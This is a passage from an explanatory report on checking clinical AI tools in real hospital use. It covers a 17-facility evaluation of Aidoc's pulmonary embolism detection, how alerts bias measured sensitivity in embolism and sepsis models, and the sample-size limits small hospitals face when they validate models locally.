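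The choice of measure also affects which problems a hospital detects. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well, but their predicted risks became less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the loss of accuracy.

### Lung clot software at 17 facilities

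*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of a commercial product in routine use. It evaluated Aidoc's software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, using two years of CT scans from the 17 facilities of an academic health system. A language model read the radiologists' reports to determine which patients had a clot, and it agreed with human readers on 97% of a sample of 200 reports. The table compares the results with those Aidoc submitted to the FDA, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

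| | Manufacturer's test | 17 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 499 | 30,678 |
| Sensitivity | 94.9% (91.0–97.4%) | 86.8% (85.6–87.9%) |
| Specificity | 94.0% (90.6–96.5%) | 99.1% (99.0–99.3%) |

The software missed about 430 of the 3,279 scans with a clot. At the manufacturer's sensitivity, it would have missed about 170. It raised about 240 false alarms. At the manufacturer's specificity, it would have raised about 1,630.

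A higher alert threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so the lower sensitivity does not prove that the software was worse at distinguishing positive scans from negative ones. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the health system used the version the FDA had cleared. They also had only a yes-or-no result for each scan, so they could not calculate an AUROC. The patients differed too, and the researchers had excluded about 24% of the original scans because the image was poor or the report was inconclusive. They therefore advise against treating the results as directly comparable.

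A second Aidoc product looks for clots on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It found 336 of 457, a sensitivity of 73.5%, compared with 89.7% in the manufacturer's test.

Sensitivity varied widely with the kind of clot. The main product detected 99.3% of clots where the lung's main artery divides, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches measured. It detected 89.7% of new clots and 65.3% of older ones. A hospital whose patients more often have small or old clots should therefore expect lower sensitivity, even with the same software and scanners. Sensitivity varied much less by care setting, at 87.3% for emergency patients, 86.5% for inpatients and 83.7% for outpatients.

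The study covers 17 facilities but gives no results for individual facilities, so the software could have been failing at a small one without noticeably lowering the pooled sensitivity.

### How alerts distort later measurements

The radiologists in this study could see the software's output when they wrote the reports used to judge its accuracy. Mansuri and colleagues think this most likely made the software look better, because a flag can lead a radiologist to find a clot that would otherwise have gone unreported.

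Suppose 100 patients have a clot and the software flags 80 of them. Radiologists working alone would find 85% of both the flagged and the unflagged clots. They would report 68 flagged clots and 17 others, so the software's measured sensitivity would be 68 out of 85, or 80%. If the radiologists instead saw the flags and, on a second look, found all 80 flagged clots, their reports would contain 97 clots. The measured sensitivity would rise to 80 out of 97, or 82%, even though the software had not changed. The three clots that both the software and the radiologists missed would count as correct negatives in either case.

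Mansuri and colleagues argue that specificity is not inflated, because a flag still counts as a false alarm if the radiologist reports no clot. Their argument holds unless the flag leads a radiologist to report a clot that isn't there.

Sepsis alerts can distort a model's measured performance in either direction. An alert can make the model look more accurate by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label. But it may also lead to treatment that prevents organ failure, so the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and a useful alert is counted as a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alert, the model flags 60 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 15 of the 60. The measured sensitivity is then 45 out of 85, or 53%, instead of 60%, and it falls further as early treatment prevents more cases.

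The stable sepsis rates at the four health systems do not rule out such distortion, because one effect adds recorded cases and the other removes them, so the two could partly cancel out. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution to this problem. Results from a silent trial are therefore especially valuable, because a hospital can't easily run one once its staff use the alerts.

### Who can do the testing

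Developers such as Epic advise customers to validate models locally. This advice is reasonable because no test before sale can cover every hospital's patients and equipment, and only the hospital can say how many alerts its staff can handle.

Critics reply that the hospitals with the fewest resources are the least able to follow the advice. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Nong and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may skip thorough testing because of its cost, because they lack technical skills or financial incentives, or because they believe nobody requires it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that a technology gap at rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients can lead to unequal care.

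Even with enough money and expertise, small hospitals would have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 3,000 encounters a year and sepsis in 1.8% of them would see 54 cases. After a year of silent testing, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The hospital could detect a model that failed badly, but not one that was moderately worse than advertised. Large systems have enough cases, so low case counts cannot fully explain why many system members in the survey had mostly untested models.

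Wu and colleagues want regulators to require tests at several sites before approval and surveillance afterwards. Mansuri and colleagues also call for mandatory, standardised surveillance. These measures would help individual hospitals only if the results were published by site and each site had enough cases. AuntMinnie describes a proposal for trials of at least 2,000 patients at several centres after clearance. If a trial of 2,000 patients were spread evenly over ten hospitals and 10% of patients had the condition, each hospital would have about 20 cases, and a sensitivity of 80% there would have a margin of error of about 18 points. A small hospital would learn more if developers published separate results for each of their larger customers, along with their patient mix and equipment, because it could then look for hospitals similar to itself.
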